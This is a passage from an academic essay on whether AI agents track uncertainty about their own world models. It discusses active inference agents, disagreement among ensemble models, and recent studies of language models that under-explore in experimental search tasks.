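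The agent's confidence in its policies, measured by how strongly it favors some over others, rises sharply when it adopts a rule. Some of this rise is built in, because the program also turns on the agent's preferences and makes it plan further ahead at that moment. The confidence can also be misplaced, as in one of the 64 games, where the agent adopted a wrong rule after only six trials. If odds of 9 million to 1 were accurate, an error in so few games would be extraordinary, so the agent was far too confident in its own model at least once.

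### Is this confidence about oneself?

There is a good case that uncertainty about one's own world model is uncertainty about oneself. The model's parameters belong to the agent, and learning changes them while the world stays the same. If two agents face the same pair of dishwasher guides, the more experienced agent's models will disagree less. This kind of uncertainty passes the test used earlier for tool calls, since a more knowledgeable agent in the same position would not need to experiment. To escape the noisy television, an agent must also distinguish what it hasn't learned from what nobody could predict.

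It also matters what the model predicts. If it predicts where the agent's own actions lead, it is the kind of model whose reliability the rat in Hesp and colleagues' work estimates.

However, the agent need not represent the parameters as its own. Each of the five models makes a prediction about a repair guide, and the variance measures how much those predictions differ. The agent can add the variance to a score without representing any learner whose knowledge is incomplete. The same program could compute the disagreement among five human experts and use it in the same place in the formula.

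Disagreement can also fail to track reliability. Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, studied an active inference agent that drives a simulated car and plans by imagining up to 15 steps ahead. The agent's internal state distinguished roads with an obstacle from clear ones with a discrimination score of 0.85 while it was receiving camera images, but only 0.71 while it was imagining the future. Five parts of its model made separate predictions, and their disagreement was supposed to show when the model was unsure. But the disagreement was no higher when there was an obstacle to lose track of (a score of 0.52, barely above chance), because all five parts missed the same thing. Without being given the obstacles' coordinates, the car avoided none of them. The study used a single trained model, but the weakness is general, since models that learn from the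 same data can all be wrong in the same way.

I think parameter uncertainty satisfies the third condition in a weak sense, because it is about the agent's own knowledge and accounts like Deane's don't require the agent to have a concept of itself. Hou and colleagues' learning-progress agent comes closer to a self-assessment, because one of its networks predicts another's errors. *Losing Ourselves* similarly suggests that a creature tracks how fast its errors are shrinking.

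Neither quantity affects an agent's choices the way policy precision does. The rat follows all its plans less firmly when its precision falls, whereas an exploring agent that is unsure about one action becomes more likely to take that action, and its other choices need not become more random.

### Do language models explore what they are unsure about?

Most language-model agents have no ensemble and no formula for information gain, so any exploration has to come from training. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 explore in proportion to uncertainty. Each model had to find good proteins, catalysts or reaction conditions by proposing small batches of experiments, usually over ten rounds. The researchers looked up the results in existing data and used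 a separate statistical model to estimate how uncertain each proposed experiment's outcome was.

The language models kept to what they had already seen. When they reasoned first, their choices were less uncertain than those of a *greedy* program, which always picks the highest predicted value without trying to explore. Their proposals also closely resembled experiments already listed in the prompt. Yet 92% of their written reasoning mentioned exploring. How strongly a model expressed this intention was unrelated to how novel or rare its choices were, and telling the models to explore didn't help.

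Giving the models a tool that estimated uncertainty moved their choices about halfway toward those of programs that seek out uncertainty. When the researchers also removed the past results from the prompt, so that the models could use them only through the tool, the models chose options about as uncertain as those chosen by posterior sampling. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models would explore if they could identify the uncertain options, but can't because they focus on the results in the prompt. The experiment that removed those results supports the claim about the prompt, but it is weaker evidence that the models can explore by themselves, since they depended on a tool designed to explore.

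Akke and colleagues found that the language models stuck equally closely to past results regardless of how much the prompt revealed about the chemistry. The uncertainty in this study is the statistical model's, and a language model that knows some chemistry might reasonably be confident where the statistical model is uncertain. But in one version, words such as "car" and "tree" replaced all the chemical terms, so knowledge of chemistry could not have justified the models' caution.

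Words can also affect exploration directly. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave language models a choice among actions with unknown rewards and varied the actions' names. Names that suggested which action was good made the models explore less. This improved their results when the names fit the rewards and severely worsened them when they didn't. Exploring less after a credible hint is sensible, but the models kept trusting the names when experimenting would have shown that they were misleading. They were relying on learned associations with words when they should have relied on an estimate of how little they knew about the rewards.

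Training agents to complete tasks may make this worse. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that agents trained this way by reinforcement learning behave narrowly and repetitively, acting on what they already know before they have learned enough about a new environment. The researchers alternated this training with exploration training, which rewarded the agent according to how many important places, objects and possible actions it discovered. They then let the agent explore before starting its task, and it did better. This is some evidence that agents can learn to explore, but an agent can earn a reward for discovering many things by exploring out of habit, without estimating what it knows least about.

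### Revision by results

Agents that learn a world model clearly meet half of the fifth condition, because results change both the model and the uncertainty attached to it. In *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025), agents' scores for their policies shifted for the first 30 to 40 episodes and settled only once the agents had learned where their actions led. But how much an agent revises its model depends on its goals. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) found in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that agents performed best when their preferences were shaped to guide them toward their goal, but these agents learned less about how their environment worked.

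An agent can also stop revising its rules too early. After Friston and colleagues' agent adopts a rule, the program can multiply the evidence for that rule by a large number, such as 512, to prevent further experimenting. If the rule is wrong, the agent would then need very many bad results to abandon it. The researchers mention that the designer can choose to leave the agent more impressionable instead.

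The other half of the condition is that one estimate serves many tasks. Parameter information gain has an advantage here because it doesn't depend on the agent's goal. Kandemir and Çelikok show that this matters when someone sets the agent new goals after seeing what it has learned. Bayes-UCBVI tracks uncertainty only as it affects the current goal, and in this setting it can lose almost as much as an agent that never learns. The repaired active inference agent remains suitably optimistic about every goal at once, although it learns more slowly than it would with a fixed goal. But all these goals belong to one environment, and none of these agents learns from failures there to trust its models less in another environment, which Deane's account would require.

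The language models that Akke and colleagues tested revised their beliefs readily, but too much. A rational agent can't predict which way its next result will move its beliefs, because if it could, it would have moved them already. By that standard, the models' beliefs moved further than the evidence justified, about three times as far after the first batch of results as after later ones. But those beliefs were about which chemicals or proteins were best, and each search started afresh. To find out whether a model also revises its confidence in itself, researchers could adapt the second-maze test suggested for the rat. If it does, a model that has seen its predictions do badly in one search should rely more on the uncertainty tool when it starts another search with unfamiliar chemicals.
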